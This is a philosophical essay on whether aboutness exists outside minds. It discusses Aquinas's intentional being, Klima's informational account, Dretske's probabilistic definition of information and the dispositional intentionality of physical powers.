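A passage about angels (I.56.2, reply to the third objection) counts against this, and defenders of the common reading treat it as a key text. One angel knows another through a species in its intellect. Aquinas says this species differs from the angel it represents in having intentional rather than natural being, not in being immaterial rather than material. He compares colour, which has natural being in the wall and only intentional being in the medium. Aquinas therefore seems to explain the angel's knowledge by the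 species' intentional being rather than its immateriality.

Following a suggestion by Robbie Moser, Băltuță replies that Aquinas was answering a narrower question. An angel and its species in another angel's mind are both immaterial, so Aquinas had to name something else that distinguishes them. It doesn't follow that he was naming what makes a thing a knower. The comparison with colour counts against the common reading, since it gives intentional being to a medium that knows nothing.

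This deals with the angels, but the air is a problem for immateriality as well. Aquinas says that a sense receives form without matter because the form has intentional or spiritual being in the sense, and colour in the air also lacks its natural being. Băltuță accepts that colour exists immaterially in air, and compares it to a text message, which exists as coded information in a telephone. Her table of the ways forms exist has the same entries for red in the air and red in the eye. If the table is right, neither intentional being nor immateriality distinguishes the eye from the air.

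She could answer that immateriality comes in degrees, and she does say that neither feature is sufficient for cognition by itself. But knowing must still begin at some point on that scale, and when Aquinas distinguishes the eye from the air, he places that point at the power of sense. Degrees of immateriality are more useful for distinguishing sense from intellect, which is where he explicitly uses them.

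Robert Pasnau's interpretation is more radical. According to Brower and Brower-Toland, it makes intentionality sufficient for some sort of cognition. That would seem to make the air a very low-grade knower, which is hard to reconcile with what Aquinas says about air and smell. Brower and Brower-Toland hold instead that intentionality amounts to cognition only in something capable of cognition, and they leave open what that capacity adds.

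### Klima's argument

Klima calls the view that only mental phenomena have aboutness the "psychological myth". He holds, and takes Aquinas to hold, that information of every kind has aboutness. He argues that a cause shapes, or in-forms, its effect, so that the effect is as it is because the cause was as it was. The effect therefore carries information about the cause, even if it doesn't resemble the cause and neither of them can know anything.

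Klima develops the claim through Aristotle's example of a seal pressed into wax. The wax has a groove where the ring has a ridge, so it does not have the ring's shape but, in a way, the opposite one. The reversal is systematic, so nothing about the ring's shape is lost. Someone could press the ring into clay, fire the clay and use it as a mould to cast a second gold ring of the original shape, even though the clay never had that shape. Klima concludes that the impression encodes the shape, and that this is what Aquinas would mean by saying that the ring's shape exists in the wax in *esse intentionale*. A photographic negative works the same way, with dark spots on the film for bright spots in the scene.

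The appeal to causes also explains why aboutness has a direction. Any account based on shared form is weak here, because sharing runs both ways. If the form of a daffodil is in both the flower and the mind, why isn't the flower about the thought? The Stanford Encyclopedia gives Aquinas's reply that the form has natural being in the flower and intentional being in the mind. Klima can say more simply that the ring shaped the wax, not the reverse. He can't rely on this everywhere, though, because he also lets an animal's representations be about things they will help to cause, such as the wolf's next meal.

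Cognition adds the use of this information in a subject's vital operations, the activities by which it stays alive. Klima gives a necessary and a sufficient condition for cognitive representation. The necessary condition is that a range of features in the receiver systematically match a range of features in the objects, as states of the eye match colours. The sufficient condition is that a cognitive subject process the information as vital information, which means that the subject is adapted to react or act in response to those features.

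The wax meets the necessary condition but clearly fails the sufficient one. Plants are a harder case. Aquinas says that plants heat up and cool down but feel nothing, because they lack the balance between hot and cold, wet and dry, that an organ of touch requires. They take on heat materially, as air does. But many plants also turn towards the light they need to live. If "vital use" requires only being adapted to respond in this way, a sunflower has cognitive representation, which Aquinas would deny. If the phrase "cognitive subject" rules the sunflower out, the condition presupposes the difference between knowers and other living things. Klima might say that a plant merely reacts and doesn't process anything, but he would then have to explain how much processing is enough.

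### Fire, air and wax

Aquinas contrasts what happens in the senses with ordinary change, such as fire heating air, where the heat has natural being in the air just as it had in the fire. On Klima's account, the heated air is an effect of the fire, so it carries information about the fire and has aboutness. But then ordinary change is intentional too, and it isn't clear what distinction Aquinas was drawing.

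Klima accepts this consequence. He says that every form with natural being also encodes the form that produced it, and adds that created things carry information about their creator in this way. One defence of his view is that natural and intentional being are two roles that a single form can play. Heat makes the air hot and also carries information about the fire, while the wall's colour carries information through the air without colouring it. Aquinas writes that colour has *only* intentional being in the medium, and the word "only" would serve a purpose if other forms had both kinds.

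That preserves a difference between hot air and air through which we see red, but not quite the one Aquinas draws in his commentary on *De anima*. There he says that a form either has the same way of being in the receiver as in its source, or has a different one. He puts heated air under the first and connects intentional being with the second. Nothing in the lecture suggests that the heated air also has the fire's heat intentionally.

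In a 2009 talk, *Three Myths of Intentionality vs. Some Medieval Philosophers*, Klima had made the more modest claim that a form carries information about one thing when it informs another thing without the first thing's matter. He did not yet say that every effect does this. But Aquinas found this formula too weak, since air heated by a fire has none of the fire's matter either.

Klima's explanation of Buridan, near the end of the 2013 article, fits best. A hot object makes a cold one hot by giving it a quality of the same kind. A receiver that doesn't take on the same kind of quality can still receive information if its own qualities systematically match the object's. If we used *esse intentionale* only for the second case, we could keep Aquinas's contrast unchanged. But hot air would then no longer be about the fire, so there would be much less aboutness in nature than Klima says there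 is.

It is harder to decide whether wax is a case of intentional being for Aquinas or only a comparison. He calls the seal an apt example because wax is not disposed to the image in the way iron or gold is, so it becomes like the ring in its image but not in its metal. He has just given the same reason for saying that a sense receives form without matter, and a reader could fairly apply the conclusion to wax as well. But he then says that the sense is affected "similarly", a word that introduces a comparison, and he never says in that lecture that the shape has intentional being in the wax. Klima writes only that Aquinas *would* describe it that way.

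The test from the *Summa contra Gentiles* counts against Klima. A form with natural being makes a thing actually such, and a seal gives wax a shape that we can see and feel. Klima's point about the reversal helps here, because the wax's actual shape is not the ring's. But Aquinas doesn't mention the reversal. He says that the wax becomes like the ring with respect to the image. It seems safest to say that Aquinas offers the wax as a comparison, and that Klima turns it into a case of intentionality by an argument that is mostly his own.

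The wolf's tracks resemble the wax more than the air, because a paw presses a real hollow into the snow and the snow keeps it. So Aquinas offers less support for saying that the tracks are about the wolf than for saying that the light from its body is. The wolf's scent falls somewhere between. Aquinas had two versions of Aristotle's remark about air and odour, one in which the air *stinks* (*fetet*) and one in which it *bears* (*feret*) the species to the senses. Air that stinks has taken on a smell of its own, as heated air takes on heat, while air that bears the species is more like air that carries colour.

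None of this protects Brentano's thesis, because one mindless thing with aboutness is enough to refute it. Aquinas says outright that colour has intentional being in the air, but this threatens the thesis only if intentional being is the same thing as aboutness.

### Is intentional being aboutness?

A defender of the psychological view can accept everything Aquinas says about air and still deny that the air is *about* the wall. Perhaps Aquinas was only describing how colour gets across a room. On this interpretation, the species is a stage in a causal process until an animal receives it, and only then becomes a representation.

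Buridan even supplies a model for this reply. He says the species of colour in the air is not, strictly speaking, something we can sense. We call it "sensible" by analogy, because we sense the coloured thing through it, just as people call urine healthy because it is a sign of health in the animal. One could likewise say that the air is "about" the wall only in this borrowed sense. Buridan doesn't make this argument, since he was discussing the word "sensible" and not representation. But the argument weakens Klima's claim that "one hardly needs a clearer denial of Brentano's thesis" than Buridan's remark about air. Buridan shows that having a species is not the same as sensing, which refutes Brentano only if having a species is already being about something.

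In *De veritate*, as Brower and Brower-Toland translate it, Aquinas says that to represent something is to bear its likeness, and he often uses "species" as another word for representation. This is some evidence that he thought the species in the air are representations. Brower and Brower-Toland agree with Klima that for Aquinas even these species have intentionality, but they disagree with him about what it consists in. They think Aquinas took intentionality to be basic, so that no combination of shared form and a special way of having that form could explain what makes a concept about its object. If they are right, Klima's account in terms of information may be a good theory, but Aquinas did not hold it.

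The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes Aquinas's view of species from that of Roger Bacon, another thirteenth-century writer. Bacon thought of species as real images that stand in for objects, while Aquinas thought a species was the object's own form, existing in another way. Later in the century, Peter Olivi already worried about how a species could flow from a bodily thing and really affect the air or the eye if it has only spiritual being.

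Klima answers this objection in his account of Buridan, and the answer is perhaps the most useful part of his reading. He says that a species is a perfectly real quality of whatever receives it, as the grooves are in wax and the dark patches are in film. We speak of intentional being when we consider such a quality for the information it carries rather than for what it does to its bearer, so there is no second, ghostly kind of causation. Explaining intentional being as information makes the medieval doctrine much easier to believe, but someone who thinks aboutness belongs to minds will want an argument for that step. Dretske, who arrived at a similar view without Aquinas, at least defined that information exactly.

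### Cheap aboutness, expensive cognition

If Klima is right, an artificial system needs very little to have aboutness. The film in a camera has it as soon as light from the scene marks the film, and so does a sensor that registers the temperature of a room. So showing that a machine's states are about things would tell us almost nothing about whether it knows anything, since the air that carries a wall's colour is also about the wall, and air knows nothing.

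Cognition is much rarer, because it requires a life in which the information can be of use, and a camera has no such life. A robot that finds its charger before its battery runs out is a more difficult case. It processes information and acts on it, and it would stop working if it didn't. Someone who thinks a vital operation consists only in keeping oneself running may count the robot as a simple knower. Aquinas would not, since for him the power of sense belongs to a living body with a soul. Klima's two conditions are not enough to decide between these views.

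Klima says that what a thing is made of is not the issue, at least to begin with. Just as we can study computing functions while ignoring the hardware, he says, we can describe mental acts by the information they carry, whether they take place in a brain or in what he jokingly calls the "vaporware" of a purely spiritual mind.

Klima is more demanding about intellect. He writes that the cleverest chimpanzee will never do abstract geometry, balance a checkbook or drive a car by the traffic rules, because such activities need human intelligence, formed in a human society. Software now balances checkbooks and drives cars in traffic. Klima was writing about animals, and he could say that these programs depend on the skills of the people who made them. But then performing the task does not show that a thing has an intellect, and he needs another reason to say that the programs lack one.

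Aquinas had such a reason. He argued that nothing material could have universal concepts:

1. Matter makes things individual, so a form received in a material organ represents an individual, such as this man or this horse.
2. The concept *man* does not represent this or that man. It represents all men alike.
3. The intellect that has this concept therefore does not receive it in a material organ.

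Klima mentions the argument in a single sentence and compresses it too far. He has Aquinas reason that phantasms must be material because they represent singly, and infer "by contraposition" that universal concepts must be immaterial. That inference is invalid as stated, because "whatever represents singly is material" implies only that whatever is immaterial does not represent singly. To show that universal concepts are immaterial, Aquinas needs the converse claim that whatever is material represents singly, which is the first step of his argument.

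A functional account and an immaterial intellect do not strictly conflict. One can describe what the intellect does without mentioning what it is made of, and then argue that nothing made of matter could do it. Klima allows for this argument but does not commit himself to it, and he calls its implications "alleged". Someone who accepts the argument must conclude that no computer will ever have a universal concept, however well it sorts pictures of men from pictures of horses. The argument does not set the same limit on sensation, which Aquinas thinks takes place in bodily organs.

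Most people who doubt the argument doubt its first step. A sieve is a particular material object, yet it lets through every grain below a certain size, whichever grain it is. A follower of Aquinas will say that the sieve doesn't represent the grains at all, and that responding alike to many things is not the same as grasping what they have in common. The distinction is reasonable, but on Klima's account whatever passes through a sieve already carries some information about the size of the sieve's holes, and he says that a concept is highly processed information. To keep Aquinas's conclusion, he has to explain why no amount of material processing could produce a concept that applies to every man.

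## A compass and a fuel gauge: Dretske on information

Klima bases aboutness on information, but he doesn't say how closely two things must be connected for one to carry information about the other. Dretske does. He began with a mathematical theory that engineers use to design communication lines. It measures how much information gets through but doesn't identify what the information is, so he added his own definition. With that definition we can calculate whether the reading on a fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank.

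### Bits without content

Claude Shannon, an American mathematician and engineer, published his theory of communication in 1948. In this theory, an event produces more information the more alternatives it rules out. Throwing a fair die reduces six equally likely results to one, which produces log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information. Tossing a fair coin has two possible results and produces one bit.

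Dretske, in *Epistemology and Information*, uses the example of eight employees who draw straws for an unpleasant job. Herman loses, and they send their employer a memo with his name on it. The draw produces log₂ 8, or 3, bits. How many of these reach the employer depends on how reliably the memos match the draws. There are eight possible draws and eight possible memos, so there are 64 conditional probabilities to consider, such as the probability that Herman lost given that the memo names Herman. Shannon's theory uses them to calculate an average loss, called the *equivocation*:

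information transmitted = information generated − equivocation

If the memos are always right, the equivocation is zero and all 3 bits arrive. If the writer picks a name at random, the equivocation is 3 bits and no information arrives.

Two messages can carry the same amount of information but differ in content. Learning that a die landed on three gives 2.6 bits, and so does learning that it landed on five. Dretske adds that we can average amounts of information but not contents. There is no average of the information that his grandmother had a stroke and the information that his daughter is getting married. The amount transmitted also doesn't depend on whether the memos are true. If the writer always put down the name after the loser's on the staff list, every memo would be false, but all 3 bits would still be transmitted, because each memo would correspond to only one result.

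Dretske kept Shannon's idea that one thing carries information about another only if the two are not independent. A phone's ringing depends on someone dialling its number, so the ringing carries the information that someone has dialled it. Even if every prediction someone made from tea leaves came true, the leaves would carry no information about the future unless their arrangement somehow depended on what was going to happen.

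### The definition

On Dretske's definition, a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* when two conditions hold:

P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1

P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1

The signal *r* might be the position of a pointer. It carries information about *s*, such as a fuel tank, and *F* is a property of *s*, such as containing fuel. The letter *k* stands for what the receiver already knows about the possibilities, and the upright bar means "given". So the signal must make it certain that the tank contains fuel, and this must not have been certain already.

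Dretske explains *k* with a chess example. Suppose a player learns that her opponent's knight is not on a certain square. If she already knows that it could have moved to only one other square, she now has the information that it is there. Someone without that knowledge learns only where the knight is not. This may seem to make information depend on minds, but Dretske replies that we can apply the definition again to the signals from which the player got her earlier knowledge, and so eliminate *k* step by step. This works only if some signals carry information without relying on earlier knowledge. Dretske thinks some do, because information would still flow, though perhaps less of it, in a world where nobody knew anything.

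A single signal usually carries many pieces of information. The sound in a hallway carries the information that the doorbell is ringing. If the bell rings only when someone presses the button, the sound also carries the information that someone is pressing it. Dretske contrasts this with what a sentence means. If Herman says that he won't come to a party, his sentence means only that he won't come, but his saying it may also carry the information that he dislikes the host.

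### Why the probability has to be 1

Most critics of the definition object to the requirement of certainty. Why wouldn't a probability of 0.9 be enough? Dretske gives three reasons.

One concerns combining facts. Suppose a set of tracks makes it 0.91 probable that the wolf was lame and, independently, 0.91 probable that it was carrying prey. With a threshold of 0.9, the tracks would carry each piece of information. But the probability that both are true is 0.91 × 0.91, or about 0.83, so the tracks would not carry the information that the wolf was lame *and* carrying prey. Dretske finds this unacceptable.

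Copying leads to a similar problem. Dretske's *xerox principle* is that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. With a threshold of 0.9, two links of 0.91 each could give a probability of only 0.83 for the whole chain, and ten such links could give less than 0.4. The chain would then fail to carry the information even though every link met the threshold.

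Dretske's remaining reason concerns knowledge. Suppose someone draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones. The ball has a 0.94 probability of being red, but she doesn't know that it is. If information is what a person needs in order to know something, she does not have the information that the ball is red. Raising the threshold to a higher number below 1 would not help, because someone with one ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets doesn't know that she will lose either.

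The bag example matters most to someone who, like Dretske, wants to define knowledge as belief caused by information. It matters less for aboutness, since a probable sign of something might still be about it. The argument about combining facts assumes that pieces of information combine as known facts do. Evidence doesn't combine that way, because we can have good evidence for each of two claims but weaker evidence that both are true. The xerox principle is harder to give up. Without it, light could carry information about a wolf to the eye, and the eye could carry information about the light to the brain, but the brain might have no information about the wolf.

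### A gauge that is nearly always right

Suppose a car has fuel in its tank 80 per cent of the time. When there is fuel, the gauge always reads "some". When the tank is empty, the gauge usually reads "empty", but 5 per cent of the time the float sticks and it reads "some". In a thousand checks we would expect these results:

| | Gauge reads "some" | Gauge reads "empty" |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel in the tank | 800 | 0 |
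| No fuel in the tank | 10 | 190 |

The gauge reads "some" 810 times, and there is fuel on 800 of those occasions, so the probability of fuel given "some" is 800/810, or about 0.988. On the strict definition, this reading never carries the information that there is fuel, even on the 800 occasions when it is right. It carries only the weaker information that either there is fuel or the float is stuck. The "empty" reading carries the information that the tank is empty, since it never occurs otherwise.

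By Shannon's measure this is a good gauge. The state of the tank generates about 0.72 bits on average, and the gauge transmits about 0.64 of them. A definition seems too strict if it implies that the driver still gets no information that there is fuel. In *Probability and information*, Suppes objected that Dretske had moved from the real world to an idealised one by requiring a probability of 1. He did not think the mistake was fatal to Dretske's general plan.

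Dretske replies that nobody counts every conceivable fault when judging an instrument. A voltmeter's spring could weaken, the resistance of its leads could change, or a prankster could interfere, but we treat these conditions as fixed when we ask how the pointer varies with the voltage. Dretske calls them *channel conditions* and gives any departure from them a probability of 0. He compares this to calling a room empty without counting the dust and air molecules in it.

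This is a good reply for a gauge that could stick but never does. But our gauge sticks once in every twenty times the tank is empty, and ignoring such a common fault looks like assuming the answer we want. The reply works better if the failures follow a pattern. If the float sticks only in hard frost, we can treat mild weather as a channel condition, and in mild weather a reading of "some" carries the information that there is fuel.

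Dretske admits that what we treat as fixed is somewhat arbitrary or pragmatic. He answers that our concept of knowledge is just as loose, which is reasonable if the aim is to explain knowledge. The answer is more awkward for the broad view, on which aboutness should exist whether or not there are any minds, because it makes whether a gauge carries information depend partly on which faults people think worth considering. One could instead define channel conditions as whatever stays the same over some period, but then somebody has to choose the period.

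Other philosophers have given up the requirement of certainty. Lloyd's theory of representation starts from the condition that a signal changes the probability of a thing, a proposal that *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation* (1994) contrasts with Dretske's. A blog post, The Informational Turn's *Natural Information Without Truth*, describes a similar view, on which a signal need only raise the probability. Our gauge meets this condition, because "some" raises the probability of fuel from 0.8 to 0.988. But the gauge also reads "some" on ten occasions when the tank is empty, so on this view a signal can carry the information that there is fuel when there is none. Information would also be almost everywhere, since the same reading raises the probability that someone has recently been to a petrol station.

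One could also say that the reading carries the information that fuel is 98.8 per cent likely, which can be true even when the tank is empty. *Natural probabilistic information* argues that natural signs often carry information of this kind, but that Dretske's theory can't accommodate it. His definition would require a probability of 1 that the probability of fuel is 0.988, and it is hard to believe that nature contains objective probabilities of probabilities.

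### Plastic spheres and polar bears

Even if we relaxed the threshold, we could still use Dretske's argument that information has a kind of intentionality. Suppose all the spheres in some place happen to be plastic. Someone's brain state could depend on a ball being a sphere but not on it being plastic, because a wooden sphere would have produced the same state. The state carries the information that the ball is a sphere but not that it is plastic. The position after "carries the information that" is therefore intensional, like the position after "believes that".

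For a signal to carry information, Dretske requires a *lawful* dependence, one that would also hold in circumstances that never arise. If probabilities were only frequencies and every sphere were plastic, the probability that the ball is plastic, given the signal, would also be 1, and the signal would carry that information too. Dretske's thermometer carries information about his room because it would not read 72°F unless his room were at that temperature. It carries no information about your room, even if yours is also at 72°F, because it would have read the same if yours had been colder.

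The best-known version of the argument uses a compass and is associated with Dretske (1994), in *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works*. Suppose polar bears live at magnetic north and nowhere else. A compass indicates magnetic north, but it doesn't indicate the polar bears' habitat, because the needle would not follow the bears if they moved to Scotland. A course handout, Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Dretske's Compass*, sets the argument out in steps:

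1. If ascribing a property to something creates an intensional context, that thing has original intentionality.
2. Saying that a compass indicates magnetic north creates an intensional context.
3. A compass therefore has original intentionality.

People make compasses, but they don't decide which way the needle turns. A naturally magnetic stone hanging from a thread would turn the same way. So if the compass is about magnetic north, its aboutness doesn't come from its makers. This would help someone who wants to explain how to build a mind, because they could use aboutness as an ingredient without needing a mind to begin with.

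### Is a law of nature about anything?

The weak step is the general claim that intensional contexts show original intentionality. The sentence about eight and the number of the planets counts against it. So do sentences about laws. It is a law that copper melts at 1,085°C, but even if copper is the mayor's favourite metal, it isn't a law that the mayor's favourite metal melts at that temperature.

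One could object that the first step requires a sentence that ascribes a property to a thing, and "it is a law that" doesn't do this. But "By a law of nature, this lump of copper has to melt at 1,085°C" does. Even if the mayor last set his kiln to 1,085°C, it doesn't follow that by a law of nature the lump has to melt at whatever temperature he last chose. So the sentence ascribes a property to the lump in an intensional context, and most people would still deny that the lump is about its melting point.

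The compass sentence is probably intensional for the same reason. A compass indicates magnetic north because its needle depends by law on the magnetic field. If we replace "indicates" with "depends by law on", the sentence is still intensional, but it no longer seems to describe aboutness. Klima explains in a note that we have to consider situations other than the actual one to tell whether an intensional sentence is true, and that sentences about thoughts are only some of the sentences for which this is so. Laws concern what would happen as well as what does happen, so sentences about them can be intensional whether or not they involve aboutness. Klima agrees with Dretske that a compass has aboutness, but on Klima's own account of intensional contexts, this argument doesn't prove it.

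Dretske also had a more modest argument, which survives this objection. He claimed in 1983 that information has "traces" of mentality, and he wanted to use information to explain features of knowledge. If knowing that a ball is a sphere requires the information that it is a sphere, and a signal can carry this without carrying the information that the ball is plastic, then a person may know the first fact without knowing the second. A puzzling feature of the mind then has an ordinary physical explanation. A defender of the psychological view can accept this and reply that Dretske has explained how thoughts distinguish between properties, but not how they are about anything.

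Dretske later writes, in *The Metaphysics of Information*, that information is always about something, but that the objects and events that carry it, such as bricks and fence posts, "are not about anything". Taken literally, this means that a compass is not about magnetic north, though it carries information that is. But he draws the same distinction between words and their meanings. On this usage, the ink in the word "wolf" isn't about wolves, and presumably a brain event isn't about anything either; only its content is. So the distinction doesn't by itself favour minds over compasses.

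### Three orders of intentionality

Dretske did not think that a compass has as much intentionality as a belief. Turner (2014) reports that he divided the intentionality of knowledge into three types in his article *The Intentionality of Cognitive States*, and gave machines a lower-order type that he defined entirely by law-like causal relations. Dretske called the types *orders*. In each, something has the content that a thing is F without the content that it is G, although every F is G. The orders differ in why every F is G:

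| Order | Why every F is G | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First | It happens to be so | Content that a ball is a sphere, but not that it is plastic |
| Second | It is a law of nature | Content that a liquid is water, but not that it contains oxygen |
| Third | It could not be otherwise, as a matter of logic or meaning | Content that there are 23 sheep, but not that their number is the cube root of 12,167 |

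Voltmeters have only first-order intentionality. In a simple voltmeter, a current through a coil moves the pointer, and the current is proportional to the voltage as long as the resistance stays the same. Any reading that carries information about the voltage therefore also carries information about the current. But people can have beliefs about water without having beliefs about its chemical makeup, as they did for thousands of years before anyone had heard of oxygen.

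Dretske tries to explain the higher orders by what a learner responds to. When a child learns to recognise water, every sample that carries the information that it is water also carries the information that it contains oxygen. But the child doesn't take air or rust for water, although they contain oxygen too, so the child has learned to respond to water and not to oxygen. This test needs things that contain oxygen but are not water. If a law made two properties always occur together, the test couldn't show which of them the child had learned to recognise.

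Unlike information, beliefs can also be false, and Dretske needed the idea of a function to explain this. Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that his account still fails to derive the kind of intentionality beliefs have from natural relations. If she is right, the orders correctly describe some differences between a voltmeter and a believer, but they don't show that one could develop into the other by degrees.

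### Lawful dependence or a received form

Dretske and Klima agree that we differ from instruments in how we use information. Klima emphasises that a cognitive subject uses it for the benefit of its own existence, while Dretske puts more weight on how we process it. If you glance around a room with 28 people in it, your experience contains the information that there are 28, but you don't come to believe it unless you count them. To recognise an apple, you have to set aside the information about its colour, its size and the orange beside it, and keep only the information that it is an apple, so for Dretske something that passes on everything it receives doesn't recognise anything. He calls this selection a change from *analog* to *digital* coding and compares it to the difference between a picture of an apple and the statement that something is an apple.

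Dretske also explains how information, and not just the signal that carries it, can cause something. Suppose a friend has agreed to knock three times, pause, and knock three times again. The pattern carries the information that she has arrived and causes you to believe it. The same knocks may frighten a fly, but any equally loud knocking would have too. On this account, the information affected you but not the fly. This makes "using information" more precise than it is in Klima, but doesn't limit it to minds. In a thermostat, the bending of a metal strip carries information about the temperature and also closes the switch.

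They disagree about the basic relation. For Dretske, a signal carries information because it depends in a lawful way on some condition. For Klima, an effect carries information because its cause gave it the form it has. The two usually go together, since causes generally act according to laws, but there are cases where they come apart:

- **A barometer falls before a storm.** The barometer and the storm depend on the same conditions in the atmosphere, so for Dretske the reading can carry information about the coming storm. But the storm didn't cause the reading. On Klima's account, the reading is about the air pressure that did cause it.
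- **A wolf leaves a print in a wood where dogs leave identical ones.** For Dretske, the print does not carry the information that a wolf passed. Klima can still say that it is about the wolf, because the wolf shaped it.
- **A creator made everything.** Klima says that all created things carry information about their creator. If the creator exists necessarily, as Aquinas believed, then the probability that there is a creator is 1 before we receive any signal. On Dretske's definition, nothing could carry the information that there is a creator.

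Klima's relation explains how something can be about one particular wolf better than it explains how it can be about the wolf *as a wolf*, rather than as a heavy animal with four paws. Dretske's relation gives a definite content, that *s* is *F*, but most real signals are not reliable enough to carry the content we would like to give them. A thought seems to have both a particular object and a definite content, since the hunter can think of this wolf and think of it as a wolf.

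Neither relation is enough to explain the aboutness of a false belief, such as the gullible man's belief that there are elephants in your backyard. In *Intentionality, Information, and Experience*, Brandl points out that our senses and memories can deceive us too, so carrying information in Dretske's sense is not essential to a mental state. Dretske and Klima therefore have to explain what such states are about by something other than the information the states carry now, such as how the man acquired the concept of an elephant or what the belief prepares him to do.

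## Salt that would dissolve: directedness in physical powers

A grain of salt in a dry jar can dissolve in water, even if nobody ever opens the jar. Some philosophers say that the grain is directed at dissolving. On this view, if the grain never dissolves, it is directed at something that does not exist, much as the hunter was when he daydreamed about a centaur.

This is the widest form of the broad view. Klima and Dretske tied aboutness to information, which connects a thing with its causes or the conditions it depends on. But a grain of salt may never have touched water, and its directedness concerns only what it would do in water.

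Solubility is a *power*, or *disposition*, which is a property that makes a thing able or liable to do something in suitable conditions. Dissolving is its *manifestation*, and contact with water is the stimulus that brings it about. Fragility is also a power. A wine glass stays fragile even if it sits in a cupboard for a century without breaking.

Shape differs from powers such as solubility. Oderberg (2017) points out in *Finality revived* that a thing needs no stimulus to have its shape, and that nothing further has to happen for the shape to manifest itself. Philosophers call such properties *categorical*.

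### The marks of intentionality, tried on a pane of glass

In *Intentionality and the non-psychological*, Martin and Pfeifer (1986) argued that the dispositions of inorganic objects have the features by which philosophers usually recognise intentionality. John Burnheim had already made a similar claim in an unpublished paper, which Place (1999) mentions in *Vagueness as a mark of dispositional intentionality*.

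Some of Martin and Pfeifer's examples were strange. One concerned an apparatus that could affect the clouds so that it will rain tomorrow. Place (1996), in *Intentionality as the Mark of the Dispositional*, therefore repeated the test with two ordinary sentences, "Joe wants to eat an apple" and "The pane of glass is liable to break":

| Mark | Joe wants to eat an apple | The pane is liable to break |
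|---|---|---|
| Direction at something | To say what state Joe is in, we have to mention eating an apple | To say what state the pane is in, we have to mention breaking |
| An object that may not exist | Joe may never eat an apple | The pane may never break |
| Indeterminacy | Any apple he eats has a particular size, but he need not want one of that size | Any actual break leaves a particular number of pieces, but the pane is not liable to break into just that number |
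| A clause that may be false | Joe wants it to be true that he eats an apple | "It is liable to be true that the pane breaks" hardly makes sense |
| An intensional context | He can want the red apple on the left without wanting the apple Jane picked, though they are the same apple | Place found no example |

The idea of indeterminacy comes from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who observed that she could think of a man without thinking of a man of any particular height, but could not hit a man without hitting one of some particular height.

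Place thought the top three marks belong together. If a thing is directed at an event that hasn't happened, the event does not yet exist, so its details are still open. He argued that this is true of every disposition, mental or physical. He set the other two marks aside because they are features of sentences, not of the states the sentences describe.

### Acid, litmus paper and post boxes

Martin and Pfeifer thought that powers also pass the test of intensional contexts, as did George Molnar in *Powers* (2003). In Molnar's example, acid can turn a piece of litmus paper red, and red is the colour of post boxes, but he held that it doesn't follow that acid can turn the paper the colour of post boxes.

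Alexander Bird replied that it does follow, if we mean the colour that post boxes actually have. It fails to follow only if we mean whatever colour they happen to have, because repainting every post box green would not change what acid does to litmus. Similarly, a compass needle would not point to Scotland if the polar bears moved there. At most, the example shows the sort of intensionality that statements of law also have. Beliefs are intensional in a further way, since someone can believe that George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch* without believing that Mary Ann Evans did, even though both names unambiguously refer to the same woman.

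Martin and Pfeifer's own example is more puzzling. In a simplified version, acid turns a piece of litmus paper into the only pink object on a table. The paper is also the only object on the table that weighs a gram, yet the acid does not turn it into the only one-gram object there.

Oderberg explains this without intensional contexts, by pointing out that the paper already weighed a gram before the acid touched it. He compares the example with a fallacy that Buridan discussed: you bought raw meat yesterday, and what you bought is what you ate, so you ate raw meat. That argument leaves out the fact that the meat was cooked before you ate it, and the acid argument leaves out the fact that the paper's weight stayed the same. Nobody concludes from Buridan's fallacy that "ate" creates an intensional context.

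So powers probably lack this mark. Place thought this mattered little, because he believed a context is intensional only when it quotes what somebody said or would say. He supported this with Donald Davidson's observation about animals. Suppose Joe is a dog who is pleased that Victor has returned, and Victor is a bishop. We can then say that Joe is pleased that the bishop has returned, since Joe has no words we could misquote.

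I doubt that this settles it for dogs, let alone for salt.

If Victor came home in his robes and Joe growled at him, we might well say that Joe was waiting for Victor but not for the man in the robes. An animal that cannot speak would then have states with this mark, and the fact that salt lacks it would be a real difference.

### What the marks are worth

Everything material has some power. If powers have the marks of intentionality, either those marks are not unique to intentionality or everything material has intentionality.

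Martin and Pfeifer thought the proposed marks of intentionality were at fault. They called the accounts they criticised "a quick road to panpsychism", the view that everything has a mind, and wanted an account that would distinguish thoughts from solubility. Oderberg says they looked for the source of intentionality in perceptual experience, and complains that they did not explain how experience itself comes to have it.

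Place accepted that all dispositions have intentionality. He reasoned that "intentionality" is a technical term whose meaning is fixed by philosophers' criteria, and that Brentano was wrong about which things meet them. But this overlooks the possibility that the criteria themselves are wrong. If people recognised gold by its colour and shine and then found that pyrite has both, they would look for a better test, not conclude that pyrite is gold. Philosophers likewise explained "intentionality" with examples such as beliefs and fears, and they can reject a criterion that also covers things it shouldn't. Place's best reply would be that chemists discovered what makes something gold apart from its colour and shine, while nobody has discovered anything comparable for intentionality.

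Molnar also accepted intentionality in matter, though more cautiously. In *Powers*, a review of Molnar's book, O'Connor (2004) quotes him as finding "something very much like intentionality" throughout the physical world. In Molnar's view, minds add consciousness and representation to it. In *A Defense of Physical Intentionality*, Bauer (2022) identifies ten marks of intentionality and argues that only some are essential. He counts intensional contexts among the inessential ones, so their absence from powers would not damage his case.

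One can also avoid the choice by denying that powers exist. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong, who considered the idea of intentionality in the physical world strange and objectionable, tried to describe the world with categorical properties alone.

### Does salt aim at anything?

Mumford (1999), in *Intentionality and the physical*, objects that talk of physical intentionality suggests panpsychism. He asks whether a soluble substance *strives* to dissolve, or a fragile one aims to break. Bird adds that striving for something requires a concept of it and a plan for getting it. Molnar replies that this worry assumes what Brentano's followers have to prove, namely that only a mind can be directed at anything. His reply is fair, but as Oderberg says, defenders of physical intentionality must then explain what "directed" means without striving, aiming or planning.

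Mumford thinks we can do without the word. We call the grain soluble because it would dissolve in water, and perhaps the appearance of direction comes from describing the grain by what it does. A chemist could describe the same grain by its ions and their arrangement without mentioning dissolving. Defenders of powers will answer that the salt would dissolve however anyone described it. Mumford can agree, but he doubts that the salt has a direction in addition to the fact that it would dissolve.

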